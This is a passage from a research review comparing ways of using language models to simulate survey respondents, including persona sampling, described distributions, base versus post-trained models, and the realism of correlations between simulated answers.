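One possible explanation was that the personas didn't represent the people who had answered each question. Jang, Kim and Lee tested this by drawing 100 new personas for every question from its actual respondents, using the survey's weights. Correct weights on these six attributes did not reduce the distance, which was 0.48, slightly worse than before, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

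The problem was that each persona stood for everyone who shared six attributes, but its answers showed almost none of the disagreement among those people. GPT-4o answered 20 of the questions 50 times as each of five personas. It gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the 100 persona–question pairs, and for 80% of the pairs it gave one answer in more than 90% of calls.

How much error this causes depends on whether the groups' majorities agree. Suppose 70% of homeowners and 55% of renters support a new library, so overall support is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 64%. If every persona always gives its group's more common answer, simulated support is 100%, which is 36 percentage points too high. In the fireworks example, where the majorities disagree, the same rule gives 60% support instead of 62%. A mixture of rigid personas can therefore be much more accurate on questions where the groups'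 majorities disagree than on questions where they agree.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain why persona sampling failed. Across the 100 questions, its error was almost uncorrelated with the error of the described distribution (0.008). Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o described the distribution least accurately, the description had a smaller error than persona sampling (0.339 against 0.494).

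### Varying the prompt

Some simulations need an answer from each respondent, which a single description doesn't provide. For these, Jang, Kim and Lee propose varying the prompt. Each call randomly picks one of four orders for the answers, one of three wordings of the question and one of three positions for the persona text. The number of calls stays the same. On GPT-4o this reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. They repeated the comparison on three small open-weight models:

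| Model | Described distribution | Personas, fixed prompt | Personas, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.465 | 0.304 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.241 | 0.525 | 0.345 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.293 | 0.436 | 0.276 |

Two of the descriptions in the table rest on fewer questions, because Llama returned a usable distribution for only 96 and Qwen2.5 for 82.

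Changing the order and wording produced nearly all of the gain. Changing only spaces, punctuation and an opening phrase produced 13% of it, and raising the temperature to 1.5 produced about 15%.

When answers are this concentrated, almost any added variety, even pure noise, will bring them closer to a real distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee offer some evidence that the variety is more than noise. Noise would blur the differences between groups, but the gap between Democratic and Republican personas came to resemble the real gap more closely, with the correlation across questions rising from 0.57 to 0.68. On two of the open-weight models, the pooled answers also moved towards the distribution the same model described, and ended up closer to it than to equal shares for each answer.

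The method still relies on a flaw, which is that the order of the answers can change the model's choice. If a simulated renter supports the ban when "support" is listed first and opposes it when "support" is listed last, the order has determined the renter's opinion. Jang, Kim and Lee say they don't know why reordering the answers brings out this variety. Reordering doesn't always help, and on eight questions with only two answers, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's error from 0.150 to 0.222.

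### How post-training affects sampling

To find out where the rigidity comes from, Jang, Kim and Lee used artificial tasks in which the prompt states the correct distribution. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B in all 200, so the instruction changed which answer the model gave but didn't make it mix the two.

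Raising the temperature can't fix this in OpenAI's interface, which allows a maximum of 2. The log-probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75, and temperature divides that difference. A 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17.

The clearest evidence about training comes from OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage. The table gives the average distance from the stated distribution on five artificial tasks.

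| Stage of OLMo-2 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

The base model received three worked examples in its prompt and the later versions received none, which could account for some of the difference. In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and gradually moved the parameters from the base model's values to the fine-tuned model's. The distance rose from 0.236 to 0.317. When they moved the parameters 25% further in the same direction, it reached 0.410.

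Not all additional training has this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained on a great deal more text, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The version trained to follow instructions scored 0.540.

Preference training amplifies small differences in reward. This could explain the increase after DPO, but not the one after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rewards. Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose published training recipe has no RLHF stage, also got worse, from 0.20 to 0.45. The fine-tuning examples are a likely cause. Yao and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning calibrates a model well when the examples contain each answer as often as the population gives it. Instruction datasets usually show one good reply to each prompt, which trains a model to favor a single answer. Since each OLMo-2 stage builds on the previous one, the experiment can't separate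 their effects.

### Base models as simulated respondents

These tasks involved coins and digits rather than opinions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison using 59 four-option questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. It tested three pairs of open-weight models, each pair a base model and its post-trained version. The models answered either for no particular group or for one of six: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people with high incomes and Protestants.

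In the emulation task, the model wrote free-text replies as an interview respondent, without seeing the answer options. Another language model then assigned each reply to an option. In the estimation task, the model stated the distribution directly. The table gives the average total variation distance over the seven conditions. Giving every option equal probability gave a distance of 0.271.

| Model pair | Sampling, base | Sampling, post-trained | Describing, base | Describing, post-trained |
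|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Samples from the base models were far more accurate than samples from the post-trained models, which did worse than giving every answer equal probability. The base models were only slightly better than that baseline on average, and they beat it in just 11 of 21 combinations of model and group. Measured by Wasserstein distance, they beat it in 20 of 21. They often gave the wrong answer, but usually one close to the right answer on the scale.

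Describing was more accurate than sampling for every post-trained model tested on both. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on describing, had the lowest distance (0.142). Among the smallest models, sampling from the base version (0.248) was more accurate than describing with either the base or the post-trained version.

For each of the 15 pairs among the six groups, Grief-Albert and colleagues also compared the distance between the two groups' simulated answers with the distance between their real ones. The base models shrank these distances to about 70% of their true size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The base models also ranked the pairs more accurately. Their distances had correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 with the human distances, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

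If the same ratios held for the fireworks ban, the real 45-point gap between homeowners and renters would be about 32 points with a base model and 90 with a post-trained one. The post-trained model's exaggeration may not change the city-wide total, because the groups' errors can cancel. But it would double the error that a mistake in the groups' weights adds to that total.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays a helpful assistant, which in turn plays the respondent, and that the assistant's single character narrows the range of answers. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training makes outputs less varied, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

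The results have other limits. The model that sorted the replies agreed only moderately with a human expert (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). The base and post-trained models received different prompts, and the post-trained ones ran at a higher temperature of 1.5, which should have increased the variety of their replies. Because the six groups overlap and leave many people out, their results don't add up to a persona mixture for the whole country, so the experiment compares base and post-trained models rather than the two designs.

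Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that many reported failures of simulated people come from asking an assistant to play a role. In this view, a base model already contains a mixture of personas because it learned from text by a vast number of authors. Kang has base models write life stories in reply to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", matches the stories to a target population's demographics, and uses them as personas. These personas' answers came closer to Pew's distributions than those from existing persona methods.

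A base model on its own counts as a single policy here. Matching the stories to a population corrects the model's mixture weights, as silicon sampling does. Kang's approach therefore uses both designs, and it avoids the training that makes a persona rigid.

### Describing first, then drawing

Given the gap between describing and sampling, a third option is to have the model estimate the distribution and a random number generator sample from it. For the fireworks ban, the researcher asks the model what share of residents would give each answer, and the model replies 62% "support" and 38% "oppose". The generator then picks a number between 0 and 1 for each simulated respondent. A number below 0.62 means "support", and any other number means "oppose". If the simulation needs text, the model can write a reply that expresses the chosen answer.

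The model gives the probabilities, and other software uses them to make the random choice. GDPO also separates choosing an opinion from wording the reply, but there the model makes the random choice itself and has to be trained to make it with the right probabilities. This method needs no such training, and one call to the model is enough for any number of respondents. On the artificial tasks, it reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 0.52 to 0.03.

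Meister and colleagues recommended it in 2024 for models whose descriptions were much better than their samples. In their benchmark, GPT-4's distance was 0.229 when it described a distribution, 0.278 when it wrote out a string of 30 answers, and 0.550 when they read its token probabilities. Across the five models they compared, writing out answers instead of describing the distribution increased the distance by 9% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 44% (Anthropic's Opus).

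Meister and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to estimate the same distributions for two of the three datasets. The crowdworkers' distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's descriptions. They find this comparison discouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of their political opponents' opinions, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses. Claude Opus 4.6's result suggests that newer models may describe opinion much better, but it comes from different questions, so its score isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's.

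A model can't easily pick an answer at random with the right probabilities by itself. Jang, Kim and Lee instructed GPT-4o to write a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an answer. In the task with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, all of its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, below the cutoff of 0.7, so it always chose the first answer. Overall, this procedure scored 0.48, hardly better than the 0.52 for plain sampling (lower is better).

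Asking for a list of 20 answers works much better, with a distance of 0.03, but the list isn't a random sample. GPT-4o arranged its lists in almost the same order each time, and for a fair coin it mostly alternated heads and tails. Such a list only gives the share of each answer, so a researcher who needs random respondents has to shuffle it or draw from it at random. Lists with only one entry failed in the usual way.

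### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling, a prompting technique from 2025, applies the same idea to open-ended text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then drawing one joke according to those probabilities. The guide attributes the usual lack of variety partly to typicality bias, the tendency of people who judge replies during preference training to favour familiar text. This bias would narrow a model's output even if the training algorithm were perfect.

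On multiple-choice surveys, Verbalized Sampling is practically the same as describing the distribution. In Jang, Kim and Lee's test with GPT-4o, Verbalized Sampling scored 0.23 and describing the distribution scored 0.22, a difference that chance could explain. The stated probabilities may add little on open-ended tasks as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a prompt asking for all the possible answers, and sometimes worse. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 84% of the valid ones with Verbalized Sampling and 90% with the simpler prompt. The experiment didn't test whether the model gave each answer as often as people do.

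Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared Verbalized Sampling with simulated individuals in Turkey, using characters based on 2,414 real respondents to the World Values Survey. In each of four invented scenarios, groups of 40 characters chose among several options, with a separate model call for each character. On average, 69% of a group chose its most popular option, compared with 36% for the most popular option in the distribution from Verbalized Sampling. The characters' choices were most concentrated in scenarios with one sensible answer. Nobody had surveyed real people about these scenarios, so this part of the study can't show which method is more accurate.

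The study also tested the methods against real survey answers, using GLM-5.2, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Verbalized Sampling reduced the total variation distance by 0.07 to 0.10 compared with silicon sampling. The standard deviation of the answers was about half the human figure with silicon sampling and 26% to 37% above it with Verbalized Sampling. Adjusting the described distribution without moving its mean reduced that excess to 11% and the distance by another 0.02.

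### Descriptions that are too flat

Liu and colleagues found the same flatness on a larger scale in *Speak vs. Know*. They measured entropy on a scale from 0, when all the probability is on one answer, to 1, when every answer is equally likely. Averaged over six models and three datasets, entropy was 0.75 for the human distributions, 0.85 for the distributions that models described and 0.32 for their token probabilities. Descriptions therefore tend to make a population look more divided than it is, while token probabilities make it look much more united.

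A model can also score well without knowing much about a population if it describes a flat distribution of answers. When OLMo-3.1-32B described opinions without being told a country, Mongolia was its second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly, so nearly any flat distribution matches them. OLMo's alignment score was 0.888, and equal probabilities for every answer would have scored 0.863. A described distribution's score should therefore count as evidence of knowledge about a population only if it beats the score for equal probabilities.

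Liu and colleagues are more concerned that when a model describes a distribution of answers, the most likely answer in it is often not the one the model itself would give. They propose averaging the described distribution with the token probabilities, weighted so that the top answer usually matches the model's own. Across the six models, this raised agreement from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from human answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338.

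Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. Studying how a chatbot will behave requires a distribution that reflects its replies, but when simulating a population, it doesn't matter which answer the model would otherwise have given, and the average is less accurate. Liu and colleagues object that a description may score well even if the model would never produce the answers it describes. The objection doesn't apply when an outside generator draws the simulated answers, because they then follow the description.

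### What describing can't supply

The main weakness of this option is that the model may describe a distribution accurately by reproducing published results from its training data. Özkan asked a model for the vote distribution in a past Turkish election, giving it people's values but not their party preferences. The described distribution was only 0.051 from the official result, but the election took place before the model's training data ended, and Özkan concludes that the model reproduced the result from that data. The simulated individuals were far less accurate, giving the largest party 88% of the vote instead of 42.6%.

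Another of Özkan's tests supports this suspicion. Changing a relevant detail in the prompt moved the model's average answer by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but changing an irrelevant detail moved it by 1.49 points, so the first shift may not reflect reasoning about opinion. Recall is harmless if the aim is to reproduce a known distribution, but most researchers want to simulate answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Jang, Kim and Lee acknowledge that there is no way to check in advance how accurate a description of a new population will be.

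A described distribution also contains no individual people, so answers drawn separately for each question are unrelated to one another. Describing every combination of answers soon becomes impossible, because ten questions with four options each have more than a million combinations. Özkan instead has the model describe the distribution for one question, then assigns answers to characters based on the described shares and each character's profile. This keeps the overall distribution realistic and still needs only one call per question, but the simulation again depends on personas, and on a rule for assigning answers to them.

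### What remains untested on frontier models

The comparison of persona sampling with describing on survey questions used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Jang, Kim and Lee tested newer models only on the artificial tasks, where GPT-5.4's average distance was 0.29, a little over half of GPT-4o's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.47. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers in 200 calls. All five newer models could write a list that matched the stated distribution to within 0.05. Newer models therefore still show a gap between describing and sampling, but its size on real opinion questions is unknown. GPT-5.4's results suggest that the gap may be shrinking in some models.

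The advantage of base models is harder to check. The largest pair that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters, and the leading developers don't release the base versions of their strongest models. Outsiders therefore can't test whether a frontier base model would sample opinions as accurately as its post-trained version describes them.

None of these experiments included a single policy trained to match the population, such as one trained with GDPO. Trained policies have come much closer to survey results than prompted ones, but those results come from other questions and measures, and mostly from smaller models. A direct test would train one model on survey shares, then compare its samples on new questions with the original model's description and with a persona mixture that uses the true weights.

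## Whether simulated respondents hold realistic combinations of views

A single policy that answers each question in a new conversation gives answers that are unrelated to one another, even if the share of responses giving each answer is accurate. Keeping the same persona for the whole questionnaire links the answers, so personas should have their clearest advantage on combinations of views. Whether they do depends on how strong that link is.

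### Opinions that are too closely linked

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min simulated the respondents of three American surveys. One asked 622 online workers 14 policy questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and asked most of them again ten days later. The General Social Survey supplied 856 respondents and 12 questions, and the third survey asked 1,284 people about federal spending in five areas. Each persona was a prompt with a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

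Two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, answered all three surveys, and GPT-6.1-Sol answered the policy survey. The table divides each statistic for the simulated public by its value for real respondents, so 1 means the two values are equal. The same ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.20 when comparing two samples of real people.

| Statistic | Qwen, three surveys | Gemma, three surveys | GPT-6.1-Sol, policy survey |
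|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold a consistent ideology. The simulated publics look as if they contained only engaged citizens. Being a Democrat predicts a persona's views on banks, taxes and veterans far more strongly than it predicts a real person's.

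GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, even though it answered the whole questionnaire in one call and could take its earlier answers into account. By Kuhn's theorem, this is enough in principle for a single policy to match a mixture of personas. The result doesn't establish that stronger models are generally worse, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered only one survey, and it did so in a different format from the other models.

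Bang, Kim and Min also drew every answer independently from the survey's overall answer shares, without a language model. A perfectly calibrated single policy with no memory would answer the same way. They then adjusted the personas' answers to match the same shares, so that the two sets differed only in how answers were combined. The table gives the correlation error, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between simulated and real correlations over all pairs of questions.

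| Survey | Two human samples | Independent draws | Qwen personas | Gemma personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy survey | 1.10 | 2.58 | 2.19 | 3.42 |
| General Social Survey | 0.72 | 1.74 | 1.47 | 2.16 |
| Spending survey | 0.26 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.19 |

On all three surveys, personas did better than independent draws with Qwen and worse with Gemma. The policy survey has 91 pairs of questions, so an error of 2.19 means that a correlation is typically off by 0.23, and an error of 3.42 means it is typically off by 0.36. Personas can do worse than independent draws, which have no correlation between opinions, if they make opinions much more strongly correlated than they are among the public.

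The excess also appears outside American politics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave 47 language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and a 68-item questionnaire about their work and their attitudes to change. The average correlation between items was 0.25 for these 100 employees, 0.22 for the full sample of 263, and 0.36 for the median model. It was higher for 42 of the 47 models than for the 100 employees.

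The models largely capture which pairs of items correlate more than others. The best of them reproduced this pattern slightly better than a second sample of 100 real employees did. The models' main error is overstating how strong the correlations are. Newer models did no better, and GPT-6.1 Sol's pattern matched the human one less well (0.45, where 1 is perfect) than the median model's (0.73).

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an earlier audit of 37 models on the same questionnaire, suggests two reasons for the inflated correlations. The more convincing one is that a model treats the persona as generally positive or negative and applies that attitude to items that real people judge separately. The other is the models' narrow range of answers, which can't be the whole explanation because squeezing every answer towards the middle by the same factor leaves correlations unchanged.

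### Why more randomness doesn't help

Raising the temperature makes each persona's answers more random, which lowers the correlations. Suppose persona $r$ gives an average answer of $\mu_{rj}$ to question $j$ over many repetitions, with independent noise around it each time. The noise on two questions is unrelated, so it adds nothing to their covariance, but it does add to the variance of each answer. The correlation between answers $x_j$ and $x_k$ is therefore

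$$\mathrm{corr}(x_j,x_k)=\mathrm{corr}(\mu_j,\mu_k)\,\sqrt{R_jR_k},\qquad R_j=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j)+\text{noise variance}}.$$

The test–retest reliability $R_j$ is the correlation between two sets of answers when the same personas answer question $j$ twice. If the personas' average answers to two questions correlate at 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.48. If noise cuts both reliabilities to 0.4, the observed correlation falls to 0.24. That may match the human correlation, but the personas' underlying views are as closely linked as before, and we could detect the difference by interviewing them a second time.

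Bang, Kim and Min ran that check on higher temperatures, instructions to avoid party stereotypes, and several kinds of backstory. On the policy survey with Qwen, and with answer shares matched within each party, the best settings of these remedies had correlation errors of 1.46 to 1.87, but their reliability was only 33% to 59% of the human level. When they made most of the same personas about as consistent as people, the errors rose to between 2.24 and 2.54.

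A simulated panel built on the inconsistent personas would show opinion changes that never happened. Over ten days, real respondents moved to the other side of the scale on 8.1% of answers, while Qwen's personas did so on 14.9% to 18.1%. But most of Gemma's personas switched sides less often than people did, and GPT-6.1-Sol was at least as reliable as people. GPT-4o also repeated its answers in earlier tests. Although these models' answers are less noisy, they still show the excess correlation.

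Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a similar trade-off in 14 models that output only a probability for each answer on a rating scale. Drawing answers at random from these probabilities brought the answer shares close to the human ones, but it weakened the match with the human pattern of correlations for every model, by more than half for seven.

### Personas with opinions of their own

A short profile leaves out most of what makes people differ. In the Lithuanian data, a regression on eleven facts about each employee predicted their answers only 1.0% better than using the share of other employees who gave each answer. So the links between real people's answers must come mostly from differences the profile doesn't record, and a simulated respondent can have such differences only if someone invents them.

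Bang, Kim and Min use a method they call Latent-Predisposition Personas. A program makes up random details for each persona once, without using any real respondent's answers, and keeps those details for the whole questionnaire.

The program first draws the persona's political engagement, which is high with probability 0.25, moderate with probability 0.35 and low with probability 0.40. Low-engagement personas are described in the prompt as rarely following politics and forming opinions issue by issue. The program then draws the importance of six values, including tradition, security and personal success. Each value is equally likely to be "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important, whatever the persona's party, so people in different parties can share a reason for their views.

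The program then sets how far the persona departs from the views of people who share its politics. For each issue, it draws a number $z$ from a standard normal distribution and compares $|z|$ with two cutoffs, $0.4k$ and $1.2k$. If $|z|$ is below the lower cutoff, the persona's views are about the same as theirs. If $|z|$ is between the cutoffs, its views are somewhat more liberal or conservative, depending on the sign of $z$. If $|z|$ is above the upper cutoff, they are noticeably more liberal or conservative.

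The scale $k$ depends on engagement. A low-engagement persona has $k=0.6$, so it follows its party on 19% of issues and differs noticeably on 47%. A moderately engaged persona has $k=1.6$, follows its party on 48% of issues and differs noticeably on about 5%. Highly engaged personas never depart from the party line.

The model answers each question as this persona, and the researchers record the probability it gives each answer. They sharpen these probabilities by raising each to the power $1/\tau$, with $\tau=0.15$, and rescaling them to sum to 1. This turns a 60–40 split into 94–6, so the persona answers consistently.

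The last step, calibration, corrects the answer shares by monotone transport, which moves probability along the scale without changing the order of the personas. Suppose the simulated public is 20% opposed to the fireworks ban, 20% neutral and 60% in favour, while the real shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. Calibration fills the real shares from the bottom of the scale, moving half of the neutral probability to "oppose" and a sixth of the supporting probability to "neutral". It applies the same rule to every persona, so one that was 10% neutral and 90% in favour becomes 5% opposed, 20% neutral and 75% in favour.

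This step needs only published totals, which the researchers can apply to the whole population or separately to Democrats, independents and Republicans. But it makes some personas less consistent, as in the example.

### Results of the method

When shares were matched for the whole population, the new personas had a lower correlation error than independent draws on all three surveys with both open models. On the policy survey, the errors were 1.85 with Qwen and 2.05 with Gemma, compared with 2.58 for independent draws. The persona design can therefore produce more realistic combinations of views than independent draws, as expected from its structure, but ordinary demographic prompts don't reliably do so.

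Bang, Kim and Min also compared the method with other personas at 90% of human reliability, matching shares within each party. The method had the lowest error in all six combinations of survey and open model. On the policy survey with Qwen, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two human samples. The margin was smallest on the spending survey with Gemma, where the errors were 0.54 and 0.60 and the method had the lower error in only 76% of random half-samples. Two human samples differed by 0.26 on that survey, so sampling accounts for about half of the method's error.

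Most of the improvement came from the departures from the party line. Removing them raised the error on the policy survey from 1.68 to 1.85 with Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 with Gemma. Replacing all the added details with hobbies and daily routines raised the error to 2.10 with Qwen and 2.51 with Gemma.

Because the program draws each issue's departure independently, the departures weaken correlations much as noise does, but they persist to the second interview. Much of the realism therefore comes from the researchers' assumptions about how publics are made up, and less from the model's knowledge of which views go together. With Qwen, shifting the answer probabilities directly by the same random departures worked almost as well as describing them in the prompt (1.74 against 1.65). With Gemma, the direct shift barely helped (2.46 against 1.70), so the model's own interpretation of the descriptions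 mattered.

Several faults remain. The researchers have to name every issue in the prompt, because departures on some issues don't weaken the correlations between the others. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each departure to every question on the same issue, which doubled the correlations within issues. When party shares were matched, a reminder that people often hold mixed views did better on that model (1.91 against 2.22).

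The personas also overreact to what they read. News stories moved real respondents' opinions on the spending survey by 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's ordinary personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the new ones. All three surveys concern American politics, where party is the main division, so the method might need adjusting elsewhere.

### Whether each real person has a counterpart

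Two populations can have the same correlations between pairs of questions but contain different kinds of people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) therefore compared whole respondents in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, using 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 ANES. Within each demographic group, they measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one as the average difference between their answers.

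Their score, the respondent coverage gap, is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. Using the 95th percentile makes the score reflect the people whom the simulation covers worst. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

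The comparison included three generators that don't use a language model, all fitted to the survey records. The first matches only the share of respondents who gave each answer to each question, and draws every answer independently. The second is a mixture of two types of respondent, each with its own answer shares. The third is a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the answer shares and approximates the correlations between pairs of questions.

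| Generator | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Mixture of two types | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Six language models, shares corrected | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Independent draws from the real shares | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

None of the six models, which ranged from Qwen3.5-9B to Llama-3.3-70B and included gpt-5.4-nano, beat the generator that copies only the answer shares. That generator has an unfair advantage because it starts from the real shares, while the models have to estimate them. Once Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' shares, all six did better than independent draws, so their combinations of answers contain some real information that the wrong shares had hidden.

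The mixture of two types is in effect a mixture of two personas, and it beat every language model even after the correction. The weakness therefore seems to come from the personas that language models produce rather than from the mixture design. Fitting the mixture to one set of people and testing it on another changed its scores only slightly.

Every model also improved on both surveys when the prompt for each question contained all of the respondent's earlier answers, instead of at most three as in the main test. Gemma-4-12B on the World Values Survey and Llama-3.3-70B on the ANES then beat independent draws without any correction of their shares. Changing the temperature moved the score by at most 0.033. The stronger gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview scored slightly better than independent draws on the ANES but not on the World Values Survey, and no setting beat the copula.

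Llama-3.3-70B's simulated respondents clustered around typical people and left out unusual ones. On the ANES, many of Qwen3.5-9B's respondents had combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Training can improve answer shares without improving the links between answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions as each of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, which adds a separate adapter for each group, trained on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman.

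OpinionGPT matched the real answer shares more closely than persona prompts did for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompts did slightly better at matching the pattern of correlations between questions, scoring 0.158 against OpinionGPT's 0.090. Both scores were very poor, since two random halves of the real data scored 0.999. OpinionGPT's correlations were a little closer to the real ones in size, so the small advantage of prompting depends on the measure. Williams and colleagues suggest that separately trained adapters may diverge, while prompted personas all come from one model.

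These correlations are between group averages, so a positive one means that groups with higher average answers on one question tend to have higher averages on the other. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group leaves this score unchanged. Accordingly, their generator of independent answers scored 0.994. The comparison is evidence about whether groups differ in the right way across questions, but not about whether individuals combine views realistically. It is also weak evidence about fine-tuning on survey results, because OpinionGPT was trained on forum posts.

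*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) fine-tunes models directly on surveys. A model fine-tuned on complete questionnaires, with its earlier answers in the prompt, captured the relationships between answers better than one fine-tuned on single questions, but it usually predicted the share of people giving each answer less accurately. The paper combines the two models by generating many complete questionnaires with the first, then changing how often each is drawn until the share giving each answer matches the second model's prediction.

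For example, suppose 60% of the candidate questionnaires support both a tram and a cycle lane, 10% support only the tram, 10% only the cycle lane, and 20% neither. Support for each is 70%, but the predicted share is 62%. The smallest reweighting that brings both down to 62%, measured by KL divergence, changes the four shares to about 51%, 11%, 11% and 27%. Tram supporters' odds of supporting the cycle lane are still 12 times those of tram opponents. This design needs only the transcript and doesn't use named personas.

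### Which uses need realistic combinations

A researcher who only wants to know what share of residents support a fireworks ban can ignore whether simulated respondents hold realistic combinations of views. So can a researcher who only wants the average score on a ten-question index, because it depends only on the average for each question. Results by age or party require accurate shares within each group, but not accurate links between opinions. An assistant that answers each member of the public once doesn't need accurate links either.

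The spread of an index that adds up several answers depends on how strongly those answers correlate. If ten answers each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of $c$, their total has a variance of $10+90c$. The Lithuanian employees' correlation of 0.22 gives a standard deviation of 5.5. The median model's correlation of 0.36 gives 6.5, which puts too many people at the extremes, while independent answers give 3.2, which puts too many near the middle.

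Simulated respondents must hold realistic combinations of views if they are used to find out how many people support both of two policies, which opinions predict a vote, what segments a market contains, or whether a set of questions measures a single trait. In the answers that gpt-5.4-mini generated for Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, attitudes to change and job performance correlated at 0.75, about twice the 0.37 among real employees. A regression fitted to those answers predicted real employees' performance far worse than guessing the average for everyone. Of the 47 models, 22 did no better than that guess.

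They also examined seven cases in which real employees showed no significant indirect effect of one trait on another through a third. The median model showed an effect in two of the seven and gpt-5.4-mini in six, while a Gaussian copula showed none. A researcher relying on such a simulation could publish relationships that don't exist. Simulated panels, which follow the same people over time, also need realistic reliability.

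Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend a copula over a language model for studying relationships between answers whenever real data from a similar population are available. A copula can only reproduce answers to questions in those data, so a new question requires a language model or new respondents.

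## Which design is easier to steer

After simulating one city, a researcher may want to simulate only its renters, which means asking the model for a named group. Or they may want to simulate another city, which they can do by keeping the same groups and changing each group's share of the population. A system can be good at one of these forms of steering and bad at the other.

### Changing the mix of groups

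In the earlier city, group A supports a tram with probability 0.9 and group B with probability 0.2. With 60% of residents in A and 40% in B, overall support is 0.62. Suppose a neighbouring city has 30% of its residents in A and 70% in B. Changing the mixture weights to match gives overall support of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, with no retraining.

If the caricatures replace the accurate personas, so that A always supports the tram and B never does, the mixture's estimate of support is only 0.02 too low in the first city (0.60) but 0.11 too low in the second (0.30). So a mixture that looks well calibrated for one population can still be inaccurate when steered to another.

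| Share of residents in A | True support | Caricatured personas | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

The first city's mix happens to be close to the only one at which the two groups' errors cancel. When the weights change, the total changes by the change in weight times the gap between the simulated groups. The real gap is 0.70 and the caricatures' gap is 1.00, so the total falls by 0.30 when it should fall by 0.21. If the personas are too similar, the total changes too little.

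Checking the total in a second city would have exposed the problem. With two groups, the totals for two cities with different mixes are enough to work out both groups' errors. Twenty groups would require at least twenty cities, so checking each group against survey data is easier.

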